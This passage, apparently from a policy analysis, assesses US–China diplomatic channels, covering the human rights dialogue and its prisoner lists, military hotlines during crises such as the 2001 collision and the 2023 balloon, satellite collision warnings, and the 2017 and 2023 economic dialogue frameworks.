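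The Chinese delegates made no concessions, but took the American proposals home for others to consider. Koh also asked about a boy who had disappeared after the Dalai Lama recognised him as the Panchen Lama, a leading figure in Tibetan Buddhism. The Chinese replied that the boy was fine and that they assumed the Americans trusted them. When they later invited Koh to Beijing, he asked to see the boy. They told him it wasn't necessary, so the Americans had no way to check the answer.

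By 2011 the meetings had become much chillier. Dui Hua reports that China never formally invited the Americans to that year's round in Beijing, and that the US embassy wanted few social events. Whenever Michael Posner, the head of the US delegation, raised a detainee's case, a Chinese police official shuffled through a stack of papers. The official's answer about the artist Ai Weiwei repeated what the foreign ministry had already told the press. The two sides seem to have agreed only to hold another round.

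### The prisoner lists

The prisoner lists are a better test of the dialogue than the discussions are, because outsiders can ask how many of the names China responded to. The table below draws on the Dui Hua Foundation's *Baker List, Craner List*, its *US-China Human Rights Dialogue Reconvenes in Washington*, and its reports on the 2011 and 2013 rounds.

| American list | Names | Chinese reply |
|---|---|---|
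| Secretary of State James Baker's visit, November 1991 | More than 800 | Partial, covering 17 provinces |
| Early in George W. Bush's presidency | 50 | Information on more than 90 percent |
| May 2010 round | Not stated | Information on about a third, a year later |
| 2011 and 2012 rounds | Not stated | Nothing in writing by August 2013 |
| August 2015 round | More than 100 | No promise to reply |

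A reply could matter a great deal even if no prisoner was released. The 1991 reply listed some Shanghai workers as "sentenced" when outsiders had believed they had been executed. On the scale used here, such replies count as exchanges between officials, while a reduced prison sentence counts as a government act.

The decline was partly deliberate. According to Dui Hua, the Chinese foreign ministry department that ran the dialogue decided in July 2012 to stop accepting prisoner lists or answering old ones. At the 2013 round in Kunming, the Chinese side took the American list only after an argument, and said it would be the last it accepted. Kamm recalls a meeting between China and a country he doesn't name, where the lead Chinese official played video games on a phone while a list lay on the table.

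Some evidence suggests that prisoners fared better if they were on lists that foreign governments or others gave China's foreign ministry. Dui Hua (2008) described 19 prisoners, eight of whom had been on such lists. Six of those eight received sentence reductions, compared with three of the other 11. This fits the estimate Kamm gave Congress in 2005 that being on a list tripled the chance of clemency. But the sample is small, and even if listing had no effect, a gap at least this wide in favour of listed prisoners would occur about 5 percent of the time. People who draw up lists may also favour well-known prisoners or those whose cases look hopeful, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

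Dui Hua's totals are much larger but harder to interpret. Between April 1999 and December 2025 it submitted more than 550 lists with over 2,000 names, mostly directly to the Chinese government, and more than 500 of those people, roughly a quarter, received clemency. *International Attention and the Treatment of Political Prisoners* (Gruffydd-Jones 2021) examined 789 sentenced political prisoners in China whose release was on record and found that 29 percent had been released early. Dui Hua's share could rise, because some of its prisoners may still be serving their sentences or may have received clemency that nobody reported. But the current total doesn't show that listed prisoners did better than others.

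Individual records are more suggestive. Dui Hua and its partners put Xu Zerong, a military historian serving 13 years, on 28 lists and received 26 responses. His sentence was cut three times, by 24 months in all. Dui Hua has also asked about 82 inmates of Guangdong Women's Prison since 2015 and counts 50 who benefited from clemency. Nearly all of this happened after the official dialogue had stopped, so Chinese officials were evidently willing to discuss prisoners without it, at least with a private group that asked quietly.

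### Releases before summits and UN votes

China has often freed a prominent prisoner shortly before an important meeting or vote, but the dialogue is only one possible reason. China released three prisoners before the UN's spring 2004 human rights session. Human Rights Watch (2004) replied that none of them should have been in prison, and warned Washington not to trade a resolution for "more empty promises". The United States went ahead with its resolution, and China suspended the dialogue.

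A year later, on 17 March 2005, a US official cited limited progress in announcing that Washington would not seek a resolution, according to CECC (2005), a US congressional commission on China. The same day, the New York Times reported that China had released a political prisoner ahead of a visit by Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice. Beijing may have wanted to avoid the resolution, improve the mood of the visit, or both. The release can't have come from a recent round of the dialogue, because the last was more than two years earlier, but officials had held expert talks about prisoners since then.

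A release is also weak evidence of how many people remain in prison. The day after the 2011 round, the Chinese authorities freed Teng Biao, a human rights lawyer who had disappeared, and detained another human rights lawyer, Li Fangping.

Gruffydd-Jones used CECC's database of political prisoners to test whether foreign attention helped them. Detainees whose cases appeared in the New York Times, an Amnesty International appeal or the State Department's annual report were about 70 percent more likely than others to be released before sentencing. After sentencing, publicity made no difference on average. In later years, sentenced prisoners whom the State Department had named seemed less likely to be released early, though changes in data quality make that trend uncertain.

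Releases around summits followed a similar pattern. In the four weeks on either side of a high-level US–China meeting, releases before sentencing rose by about half, while early releases of sentenced prisoners did not rise significantly. Diplomacy therefore probably prompted some of the releases around summits, but mostly of people the authorities had not yet sentenced. Five of the eight people the American side named publicly after the 2013 round were already serving sentences.

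These findings don't refute Kamm's claim about quiet requests, because Gruffydd-Jones measured publicity and could not tell which prisoners diplomats had raised in private. A fair test would need the complete government lists, including the names that produced no result.

### Did the talks replace pressure?

Human Rights Watch (2012) called many of these dialogues "largely a rhetorical shell" and complained that China often presented the meeting itself as a human rights "deliverable". The group told Canadian legislators, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that talking is no better than silence when it is "a substitute for action". Chinese Human Rights Defenders, another campaign group, asked in a statement carried by Amnesty International UK whether the result was "merely the convening of the dialogue".

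The record at the UN gives this criticism some support. The European Union stopped backing resolutions on China in 1997 and relied on its own dialogue instead, according to FIDH's *EU Must Sponsor China Resolution*. The United States did not pursue a resolution in 2003, a few months after China made commitments in the December 2002 talks. By March 2004 a State Department spokesman was saying these "commitments were made, but not carried out", VOA reported. Lorne Craner, who was then in charge of the dialogue, had already ruled out an early return to it, saying "Talks for talk's sake is not enough", according to the International Campaign for Tibet.

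It's less clear that China would have changed if Western governments had refused to talk. In most years the United States had to sponsor its UN resolution alone, and China's allies blocked debate on it. A public debate might have embarrassed Beijing, but there is no good evidence that it would have freed more prisoners.

The dialogue was also supposed to keep human rights out of more important meetings. Dui Hua says China wanted the 2011 round largely for this reason. Kurt Campbell, a senior US diplomat, had warned Chinese officials that Americans would raise human rights repeatedly at the Strategic and Economic Dialogue that May unless the round succeeded. China agreed to the dates, but the Americans still raised human rights at the May meeting.

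Critics mainly wanted benchmarks. Uzra Zeya, who led the US delegation in 2013, was asked about them twice. She said she wanted a "more results-oriented approach" but "wouldn't frame that in terms of benchmarks" (Zeya 2013, *Uzra Zeya, Press Conference following U.S.-China Human Rights Dialogue, August 2, 2013*). Human Rights Watch wanted the United States to demand that China commit to elections for its leaders, which no dialogue was going to produce. A more modest benchmark, such as the share of listed names that China responded to, would have shown by 2011 that the talks were getting worse.

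Defenders say the talks kept cases open and gave officials information. Kamm says that even when the foreign ministry doesn't reply to questions, it passes them on to other ministries and courts, which occasionally act. His best example predates Dui Hua and took place outside the dialogue. In 1991 he gave a Chinese official a note about two brothers in a Hunan detention centre, and the brothers later told him that the police had begun to treat them better that same day. Li Fangping, the lawyer detained in 2011, conceded that the dialogue "achieves little in the short term" but thought it made more Chinese people aware of their rights.

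The argument about information is much weaker for the last rounds than for the period when China was responding on nine in ten of the prisoners named. In the last rounds, Washington got no written replies, and Zeya said that what the Chinese told her delegation about individual cases "fell short of our expectations".

### Beijing's case for an exchange between equals

Chinese officials objected to a format in which one government examined the other. Before the 2012 round, Vice Foreign Minister Cui Tiankai said China would talk "on the basis of equality and mutual respect" and hoped to give "our American friends" a more accurate understanding of the country, according to MPR News' *US, China begin annual human rights dialogue* (2012). A commentary in the state-run China Daily (2016) blamed failed dialogues on "impatience to hear and eagerness to pass judgment".

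After the 2015 round, the head of the Chinese delegation, Li Junhua, said his side had raised racial discrimination, the police killing of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, and American mass surveillance abroad. Li said that about 20 Chinese lawyers had been detained and prosecuted, and that they had broken the law. Malinowski had said the crackdown affected more than 250 lawyers, activists and relatives, a figure that included people the police had only questioned.

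By the test applied to China, Beijing's complaints achieved no more than Washington's. Koh conceded in 1999 that the United States was "not perfect" and explained what it was doing about its problems, but none of the participants, in their accounts, credits the dialogue with changing American policy. The Americans also seem to have missed an opportunity in 2013, when China showed them a women's prison. Dui Hua noticed real Chinese interest in UN rules on women prisoners, but the visitors criticised the staged scenes of gardens and performances. Dui Hua thought that the United States arguably treated women prisoners worse than China did, and that Washington had shown little interest in the rules.

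### Why the results were so thin

Because the two governments had no shared aim, every concession was politically difficult for Beijing. Banning a family of drugs carries little political risk for the Communist Party, and both governments say they want less trafficking. Freeing a dissident may weaken the Party's control, and doing so at American request implies that the conviction was wrong. In the climate talks and on much of the trade agenda, by contrast, China often had its own reasons to want what the Americans were asking for.

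Washington also had little to offer in the human rights dialogue. Its main leverage had been China's trade status, which President Clinton renewed without human rights conditions in May 1994. A senior Chinese official told Kamm that once China had shed the post-1989 sanctions and joined the World Trade Organization, it no longer felt a need to hold the dialogues or make concessions on human rights. In the drug talks, by contrast, Washington postponed or cut tariffs and took a Chinese police institute off a trade blacklist, and China changed its rules soon afterwards.

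The two governments had so little else to trade that they bargained over the meeting itself. China could offer a round of talks to head off criticism or cancel one to show anger, and American officials used some of their influence to get a date set. China also halted climate, drug and military talks in 2022, but when the climate and drug talks resumed, officials had projects or chemical controls to work on.

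The lack of a concession to offer China probably mattered most. In the early 1990s, when Congress was still threatening China's trade status, China released dozens of political prisoners and signed a memorandum on prison labour, even though the two governments disagreed about human rights at least as sharply as they did later.

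## Conduct in crises: military hotlines and incident channels

Cancelling a round of human rights talks was one of the few ways either government could show anger. Cancelling military contacts for the same reason is more dangerous, because officers need hotlines and safety talks most when the two governments are angriest.

The number of meetings held or calls answered shows little about whether these channels work. As a hypothetical example, if officers answered 49 test calls and holiday greetings over ten years but ignored the one call that followed a collision, they would have answered 98 percent of calls and still failed in the only crisis. A fairer test would be whether anyone answered during crises, how soon, and whether that person could speak for the government.

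### Four arrangements since 1998

American officials took the idea of a hotline with China from the Cold War. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow had to wait for each other's messages to be decoded and translated, and they set up a direct line afterwards. The American and Chinese presidents got a direct line in 1998, in response to the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, according to *A Crisis in Communication* (Chen 2023), a commentary from a Singapore research institute.

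The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, also from 1998, created a forum rather than a hotline. Naval and air officers meet there to discuss safety at sea and in the air, usually long after any particular incident.

The defence ministries had no line of their own until 2008. Patterson's *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries* reported that President George W. Bush raised the idea with Hu Jintao in September 2007 and that the Pentagon announced an agreement the following February, after years of talks. According to *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline during the spy balloon* (2023), an Associated Press story published by Fortune, one side requests a joint call or videoconference on encrypted equipment. The other side then has 48 hours or more to respond, though senior officials can also talk immediately.

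In November 2014 the two governments announced rules of behaviour for encounters between their ships and aircraft. Such rules have an advantage over a hotline because a pilot or captain can follow them without reaching anyone in the other capital. But the White House said at the time that it still wanted to develop an annex on encounters between aircraft, one of which had already killed a Chinese pilot. Chen considers these arrangements less binding and less effective than those Washington had with Moscow.

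### The collision of 2001

On 1 April 2001 a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese F-8 fighter collided over the South China Sea. The fighter crashed, and the damaged American plane made an emergency landing at a military airfield on the Chinese island of Hainan with 24 people on board.

Washington's first aim was to learn whether the crew were unhurt. A State Department official recalls in ADST's oral history *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016) that this required "some direct interaction" with the Chinese, and that CNN was leading with the story by noon in Beijing. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, says in The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part I* that the foreign ministry was not accepting his calls. He needed almost half a day to find someone there to talk to, according to the Los Angeles Times (2001). US officials told the newspaper that part of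 the delay arose because the collision happened on a Sunday, when most Chinese government offices close.

China held the crew for 11 days. It announced their release on 11 April, the day Prueher delivered a letter to the foreign minister, according to a Hoover Institution chronology.

A quick call after the 2001 aircraft collision would probably have eased the first day, but it probably wouldn't have ended the crisis much sooner. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) lists the two governments' disagreements over the cause of the collision, the release of the crew and plane, whether Washington would apologise, and whether China could inspect the aircraft. These were real disputes rather than misunderstandings, and they continued after the two sides were talking. A hotline is more useful for preventing a second incident while the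 first is unresolved.

### The telephone link's first real test

Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the first call on the new phone link in April 2008. According to *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (Baker, 2008), he congratulated his Chinese counterpart, Liang Guanglie, on a recent promotion, and they discussed how "substantive dialogue" could prevent miscalculation. That October, China suspended military dialogue because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

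The following March, Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship, the USNS Impeccable, in the South China Sea and demanded that it leave. Kristen Gunness, who was then advising the US chief of naval operations, told the Associated Press that when the Americans called, "No one answered. It just rang." Officials from the two militaries talked about 24 hours later, within the 48 hours the 2008 agreement allows. China may therefore have complied with the text of the agreement even though the link failed at its purpose.

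### The balloon of 2023

In early February 2023 a large Chinese balloon crossed the United States. US officials called it a spy balloon, while China said it was a civilian weather balloon that had drifted off course. Beijing did not answer senior US diplomats' first questions, according to Chen, and then shared information slowly, apparently because it did not think the balloon was a serious matter.

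Hours after an American fighter shot the balloon down, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, who declined. China's defence ministry did not deny the refusal, and said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue and had "seriously violated international norms" by shooting the balloon down.

Beijing also objected that the balloon was not a military matter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and a call between defence ministers would have undercut that position. Washington had withdrawn contact that week too, cancelling Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing, which was meant to repair relations and might have restored some of the suspended military channels.

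### The calls that China took

The table below lists the best-documented American attempts to reach Chinese leaders or officers at tense moments. It draws mainly on Chen and Fortune.

| Date | Occasion | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Fear of a Pakistani nuclear test | President Clinton reached Jiang Zemin on the leaders' hotline |
| 1999 | US bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade | Attempts failed |
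| April 2001 | Aircraft collision | Contact after almost half a day |
| March 2009 | Confrontation with the Impeccable | Contact after about 24 hours |
| January 2021 | Attack on the US Capitol | China's General Li Zuocheng took the call |
| August 2022 | House Speaker Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Attempts failed |
| February 2023 | Balloon shootdown | Defence minister declined |

Clinton used the hotline to ask Jiang to help dissuade Pakistan from testing a nuclear weapon. The call went through, but Pakistan tested one anyway that May.

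The call in January 2021 is the best case for keeping these lines open. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, to assure him that the US government was stable and would not attack China pre-emptively. They talked for over an hour. Chen thinks Li took the call largely because Beijing was unsure where American politics was heading. Nobody can show that the call prevented anything, but Li heard directly from the top American officer when Beijing might have misread events in Washington.

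In both successful cases, China had no fresh grievance against the United States. In the other five, it had one or soon claimed to, and American officials got no prompt answer. Seven cases are too few to prove a rule, and the list probably overrepresents failures, because American officials have complained publicly about unanswered calls, while Milley's call stayed secret for months and other useful calls may still be secret.

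The two governments also sometimes disagree about why contact failed. In May 2021, Pentagon officials told reporters that China's top military officer had not responded to three attempts by US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's office to reach him. The state-run Global Times replied that China had already offered Austin a conversation with its defence minister, according to The San Juan Daily Star. The two governments seem to have disagreed over which Chinese official was Austin's counterpart, and no call took place during the dispute.

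### Why Beijing doesn't answer

The equipment works. David Sedney, the former Pentagon official who negotiated the 2008 link, said Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked Americans for holiday greetings. When the subject was sensitive, he said, they promised to call back once their leaders were ready to talk, and then "nothing would happen".

Sedney's account fits a common explanation, that Chinese officers can't speak for their government without clearance. In China, according to the Associated Press story in Fortune, political leaders consult slowly and generals aren't free to talk to their rivals in real time. The leaders may also need time to find out what happened, because a leader who calls Washington in the first hour risks repeating a false story. After the 2001 collision they depended on their own military's version of events, and the Hoover Institution's study raises the possibility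 that the military lied to them about the Chinese pilot's conduct.

The need for clearance explains delays of 12 or 24 hours quite well, but it is a poor explanation for the balloon case, because China's defence ministry still defended the refusal when it gave its reasons several days later.

That refusal looks more like a deliberate show of displeasure. Ely Ratner, a US assistant secretary of defense, told senators in February 2023 that China opened and closed military channels to signal its mood. The maritime safety talks support this view. The Chinese delegation did not appear in 2020 after a disagreement about the agenda, and in August 2022 Beijing cancelled that year's round along with other military talks. The United States has done the same, though less often. It suspended military contacts after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, and President Clinton resumed them in 1993, according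 to *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan, 2014).

A third explanation is that a better hotline might bring more American surveillance flights near China's coast, which Chinese leaders object to. If a phone call can always calm things down after a near miss, the United States has less reason to keep its distance. Michael Green, an Asia adviser to President Bush, says in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that the Chinese are wary of anything that might normalise what they see as provocation. A related suspicion is that Washington wants hotlines so that it can avoid the consequences of its actions.

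It makes sense that a reliable crisis channel could encourage risk-taking, but there is little evidence that it does. After 2001, Washington had little reason to expect a prompt answer from Beijing if something went wrong. That doesn't seem to have deterred American ships and aircraft, which kept operating near China, as the Impeccable's voyage shows.

Chinese military writing suggests another motive. Chen reads the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* as advising countries to turn an unavoidable crisis to political advantage. An officer who believes this may see an early call as giving up the initiative.

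These explanations would call for different remedies. If clearance is the obstacle, the two sides could authorise duty officers in advance to exchange basic facts, but this would not help when Beijing intends its silence as a signal.

### American doubts

Some Americans who worked on these channels now expect little from them. Green says that China's military "has never been interested in these channels". In The Christian Science Monitor's *Balloon burst hopes for US-China trust-building. What now?*, Miles Yu of the Hudson Institute says that the Soviet Union accepted rules even for mutual aerial surveillance, whereas China has "consistently refused" to manage crises in this way. He overstates the contrast, since China agreed to the 2014 rules on encounters.

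Members of Congress have had a different worry, that contact might help China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2009) lists among the issues for Congress whether exchanges had improved the Chinese military's ability to fight. That concern is reasonable for visits to bases or joint exercises, but it hardly applies to a telephone call about a collision.

Chen doubts that new official mechanisms would work better than the old ones. He would reserve the hotlines for true emergencies, so that Beijing learns to take a call seriously, and build trust through unofficial meetings where officers can at least learn how the other side uses words. The Biden administration put more effort into reaching Xi and his senior civilian officials, in case the military lines went unanswered. This makes sense if the leaders decide who answers anyway, although it gives up some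 of the speed a hotline is supposed to provide.

Still, a slow hotline has some value. Lyle Morris, who handled China policy at the Pentagon from 2019 to 2021, fears another collision like the one in 2001, but in a much more hostile atmosphere. Even a conversation 24 hours after such a collision could prevent a further clash.

### Satellite warnings

One narrow channel has improved. According to Rorry Daniels, warnings that two satellites might collide once went to a fax number and later moved to a real-time email link. These warnings lose value by the hour because operators need time to move a satellite.

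In the early 2010s, the US military sent China 147 notices of close approaches in a single year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A US official quoted in The Verge Today's *US and China now have a space hotline to avoid satellite warfare* (2015) said the notices went from the military's space operations centre to the Pentagon, the State Department, the US embassy in Beijing and finally a Chinese contact. According to a US military briefing published by the National Security Archive, sending notices through embassies used up part of the 72 hours of warning. The 2015 direct link, probably the one Daniels describes, removed most of those steps.

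Satellite collision warnings were well suited to a working channel. Both countries have satellites to protect, and debris from one collision can threaten everyone's. A warning comes before the accident, so nobody has to apologise or accept blame, and a technician can send orbital data without a minister's approval.

But a direct link did not guarantee replies, and this time China was among those complaining. According to The Space Review, China said its space station had to dodge satellites from the American company SpaceX's Starlink internet network in July and October 2021. In February 2022, Breaking Defense reported, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China had emailed the American side several times about these approaches and "received no reply". He also offered to set up direct communications. A link had supposedly existed for more than six years, so either the offices that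 needed it didn't have it or they weren't using it.

Contact has since become a little more mutual. In autumn 2025 China's space agency wrote to NASA about a possible collision, suggesting that the American satellite not maneuver while the Chinese one moved. A NASA official said this was the first time that had happened (Werner, 2025, *China and U.S. take initial steps toward space-traffic coordination*). This is a better result than a meeting because an operator offered to act on a specific danger.

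Two months later, a Starlink satellite nearly hit a spacecraft from a Chinese launch. SpaceX said that, as far as it knew, nobody had coordinated the launch with existing satellites, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Warns of Near Starlink Collision With Chinese Satellites*. General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, has welcomed two recent cases in which China volunteered safety information, but says that when the US sends messages, "we don't always hear back". He asks for a direct military line in ATW's *Space Command Boss Wants Military-To-Military Communications With China*. Progress through the satellite link has therefore been slow, even on an easy subject. About a decade passed before the Chinese side first proposed a manoeuvre.

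### Military talks since 2023

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restore the policy talks and the maritime safety talks, according to Axios' *Biden and China's Xi agree to resume military-to-military communications* (2023). A year later, China's defence minister declined to meet Austin. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, called the refusal the first breakdown since the talks were restored.

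The September 2026 summit also covered military contact. Xi called for regular dialogue between the two militaries, according to Geo News' *Xi calls for regular military dialogue with US to prevent crisis* (2026). The official Chinese list of results, reported by Xinhua, includes the AI incident channel and an agreement between the militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", with no deadline. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News.

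Officials have met promptly since then, and a working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), based on a Pentagon statement, says the two sides discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate. Neither that account nor the Chinese one in Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) mentions a signed memorandum. Asked about reports that the US defence secretary and Pacific commander might soon visit China, a Chinese defence spokesperson said only that the two defence establishments were coordinating on dialogues at different levels.

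The maritime safety talks followed in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. Officers reviewed how both sides had applied the rules on air and sea encounters that year and chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). A published count of unsafe encounters, which each side could compare with its own count, would show whether these reviews change what pilots and captains do.

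A Pentagon principal director and a Chinese senior colonel led the November working group. They can write procedures, but judging by past practice, neither could decide whether a defence minister takes a call. The 2008 agreement already allows ministers to talk immediately, so another promise that they can do so would add little. The new memorandum would change more if it let duty officers on both sides answer simple questions, such as whether a crew is alive, before their leaders agree on who was to blame.

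## Meetings after a change of president: the 2017 framework and the 2023 working groups

Military channels have mostly failed because Beijing would not answer, while economic dialogues have more often ended because new US administrations tend to drop the forums they inherit and later build others. Donald Trump agreed on a replacement for the Strategic and Economic Dialogue within three months of taking office in 2017. Joe Biden did not set up new groups until the summer of 2023, more than two and a half years into his term, and they were much smaller.

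### The Comprehensive Dialogue of 2017

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up the US–China Comprehensive Dialogue at Mar-a-Lago in April 2017. It split the single large meeting of the Obama years into four cabinet-level dialogues. The split might have answered the complaint that the old forum covered too much, but three of the four dialogues met only once.

| Part | American lead departments | Meetings |
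|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy and security | State, Defense | June 2017, November 2018 |
| Economics | Treasury, Commerce | July 2017 |
| Social and cultural issues | State | September 2017 |
| Law enforcement and cybersecurity | Justice, Homeland Security | October 2017 |

The presidents also gave their trade officials 100 days to produce results. In May the two governments announced an initial ten items, several of them due by 16 July. In the Joint Commission, by contrast, fewer than one in five Chinese commitments had any deadline. On 19 July, the U.S. Treasury's *Statement from Secretary Mnuchin and Secretary Ross* listed progress on credit ratings, bond clearing, electronic payments, commercial banking and liquefied natural gas. It added that China was allowing imports of American beef for the first time since 2003.

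The table below follows four of these items beyond 2017.

| Item | First step in 2017 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Beef | China reopened its market | The listings of hundreds of US plants later expired, and China renewed more than 400 in May 2026 |
| Electronic payments | China published guidelines for licence applications | American Express received a licence in June 2020, through a joint venture |
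| Credit ratings | China opened the business to foreign-owned firms | S&P won approval for a wholly owned company in January 2019 |
| Liquefied natural gas | Washington confirmed that Chinese firms could buy on the same terms as most other foreign buyers | China put a tariff on American gas in September 2018 |

China took the promised first steps quickly, but the commercial results took much longer. American card companies received application guidelines in 2017, but the first licence came three years later. In the Phase One agreement of January 2020, China was still promising to review their applications. The commitment on credit ratings went better, as S&P could open a business without a Chinese partner after about 18 months.

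The gas item gave China little because it mostly described existing American policy, and it offered no protection once the tariff war began. Gas has not returned to the purchase lists. The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) reports that the September 2026 summit produced a deal on coal but none on gas or oil.

### One day in July

The economic dialogue met on 19 July 2017. American officials asked China to deal with its glut of steel, its subsidies to state-controlled companies and its tariffs on cars, according to Stratfor's *China, U.S.: After a 100 Days of Work* (2017). They also wanted better access to China's financial markets. A senior US official told Reuters that the two sides had a "frank exchange" but failed to agree on most of the issues that mattered to Washington (*U.S., China fail to agree on trade issues*, 2017).

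The two delegations issued no joint statement and cancelled their press conferences. The Americans cancelled first, according to domain-b's *US, China trade talks deadlock* (2017). Earlier rounds of US–China talks had ended with long joint statements. This time the Americans put out five paragraphs, two of them to thank the participants (Palmer, *The big China meeting with the 'un-Trumpian' ending*, 2017).

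China's account was very different. CGTN's *China-US economic talks end in Washington* (2017) quoted a statement calling the dialogue "innovative, result-oriented and constructive". China could cite its agreement to import American rice, which the scholar Chen Dingding mentions in *U.S. and Chinese Scholars Take on the U.S.-China Economic Dialogue* (Haenle, Jia and colleagues, 2017).

Paul Haenle, a former White House China director, thought the Americans had deliberately denied Beijing a "process" win. He believed China had expected marginal progress on easy items to satisfy Washington, as it often had before. If he was right, cancelling the press conference was a way of refusing to count the meeting itself as a result. Human rights groups had for years urged American diplomats not to count meetings as results.

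### Why the framework lapsed

The talks ended with no date for another session, according to Fox Business' *Lack of Progress at U.S.-China Talks Raises Stakes for Trump*, and the economic dialogue never met again. The main reason was probably that the Trump administration preferred a different tool, the Section 301 investigation. The US Trade Representative opened one in August 2017, a month after the failed session, and it led to the tariffs of 2018. By January 2018 his office was telling Congress that decades of high-level dialogue had largely been unsuccessful.

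China's offers were also part of the reason. Claire Reade, a former US trade official, asked at the time whether Beijing had misjudged how much it needed to concede, and whether American negotiators had failed to persuade their own president to accept a deal. The second possibility would be more worrying for any future dialogue, because a Chinese vice premier has little reason to make concessions to a cabinet secretary who can't get the president to agree.

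The two governments disagreed about the trade imbalance itself as well as the individual items. Yukon Huang, an economist at the Carnegie Endowment, said that Washington blamed the American trade deficit largely on China's surplus, while Beijing saw that surplus as a passing stage in its development. A yearly meeting was unlikely to settle this. Jia Qingguo of Peking University still expected a compromise, because the stakes were "too high for the two sides to get into a trade war", but a trade war began within a year.

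The security dialogue lasted longer and held its second meeting in November 2018, during the tariff war. Negotiators also kept talking about trade and signed the Phase One agreement in January 2020. But the standing forum lapsed. It had no working groups comparable to the Joint Commission's 16, so little remained when the ministers stopped meeting.

### The working groups of 2023

The Biden administration started at the working level instead. In August 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and her Chinese counterpart, Wang Wentao, agreed on a commercial issues group. They also set up a separate exchange of information on enforcing export controls, which limit sales of sensitive technology abroad. A month later, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and Vice Premier He Lifeng launched the economic and financial groups.

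| Group | Leads (US; China) | Known rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Jay Shambaugh, Treasury; Liao Min, Ministry of Finance | Seven, October 2023 to December 2024 |
| Financial | Brent Neiman, Treasury; Xuan Changneng, central bank | At least six by October 2024 |
| Commercial | Marisa Lago, Commerce; Wang Shouwen, Ministry of Commerce | Two, April and September 2024 |

These groups took little effort to run. The economic group's first meeting was a two-hour video call, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT*. Its sixth took place on the sidelines of the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank, which the officials would have attended anyway. By comparison, China sent about 400 officials to Washington for one round of the Strategic and Economic Dialogue. The three groups met at least 15 times in about 14 months, while the four parts of the 2017 framework met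 five times in total.

The financial working group produced the most. Its fifth round, in Shanghai in August 2024, is the best documented, thanks to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* of the two days. Officials began by reviewing technical exchanges from June and July, one of which covered the hypothetical failure of a global bank. Several of the world's most important banks are American or Chinese, and they operate in many countries. If one were failing, regulators abroad might seize its local assets to protect their own depositors, which could bring down the rest of the bank. An exercise lets officials learn beforehand who would have to make each decision and what information they would need from each other.

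The Treasury and China's central bank also exchanged letters supporting coordination during financial stress, along with lists of people to contact. Bloomberg's *Superpowers team up to tackle financial stress* also reported the exchange of lists. This arrangement closely resembles the satellite email link. There is no public account of anyone using the lists, so nobody outside the two governments knows whether they would work better than the military hotlines.

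The exchange on money laundering began in April 2024, when Yellen announced it during a visit to China. By August the officials had met twice in person and discussed changes to China's money-laundering law and how to identify the real owners of companies. China adopted a revised law that November. The adoption can be verified, but China's central bank had published a draft in 2021, so the exchange can at most have influenced the details.

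The contact lists, the bank exercise and the money-laundering talks all count as contact on the scale used here, which is still a respectable result for such a small effort. Some of this might have happened without the groups, because American and Chinese regulators also meet in international bodies. But those bodies have many members, so their meetings are a poor place to exchange direct telephone numbers for use in a crisis.

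### Overcapacity and export controls

The groups made no visible progress on the two biggest economic disputes. One was industrial overcapacity. The United States complained that state-backed Chinese factories make far more than domestic buyers want and push the surplus onto world markets. When US officials raised this in April 2024, a Chinese official replied that supply and demand are seldom in balance and that market forces should correct this, according to South China Morning Post's *Senior US and Chinese officials hold talks on 'industrial overcapacity' and anti-money-laundering*. The economic group agreed only to keep discussing "policies that support balanced growth".

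Biden's tariff increases followed a month later, and the dispute was still going on in November 2026. The group may have helped Chinese officials see the tariffs coming, which has some value, but it didn't change either side's policies.

The talks achieved no more on export controls. The 2023 exchange gave American officials a chance to explain how they enforced their rules, but Raimondo had made clear that the rules themselves were not negotiable. In October 2023, less than two months after the exchange was set up, Washington tightened its controls on advanced chips. It tightened them again in December 2024, and China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips. The economic group held its seventh round in Johannesburg as planned, ten days after the new American controls.

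This was arguably the groups' purpose. The Treasury had described the economic group as a channel to "discuss and facilitate progress", and the talks continued despite actions that would once have stopped them. The 2013 cyber working group had ended after a single set of indictments. But the officials in the new groups could not make concessions, so they were never likely to make progress on subjects that required concessions from both governments.

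### From the groups to Bessent and He

The economic group's last known round was the Johannesburg meeting of 12 December 2024, recorded in U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2024). Trump returned to office the following month. Neither government seems to have announced an end to the groups, so they probably lapsed. Shambaugh and Neiman were political appointees who left with Biden. The Chinese side had more continuity, because He Lifeng led the talks with the new administration and brought Liao Min with him.

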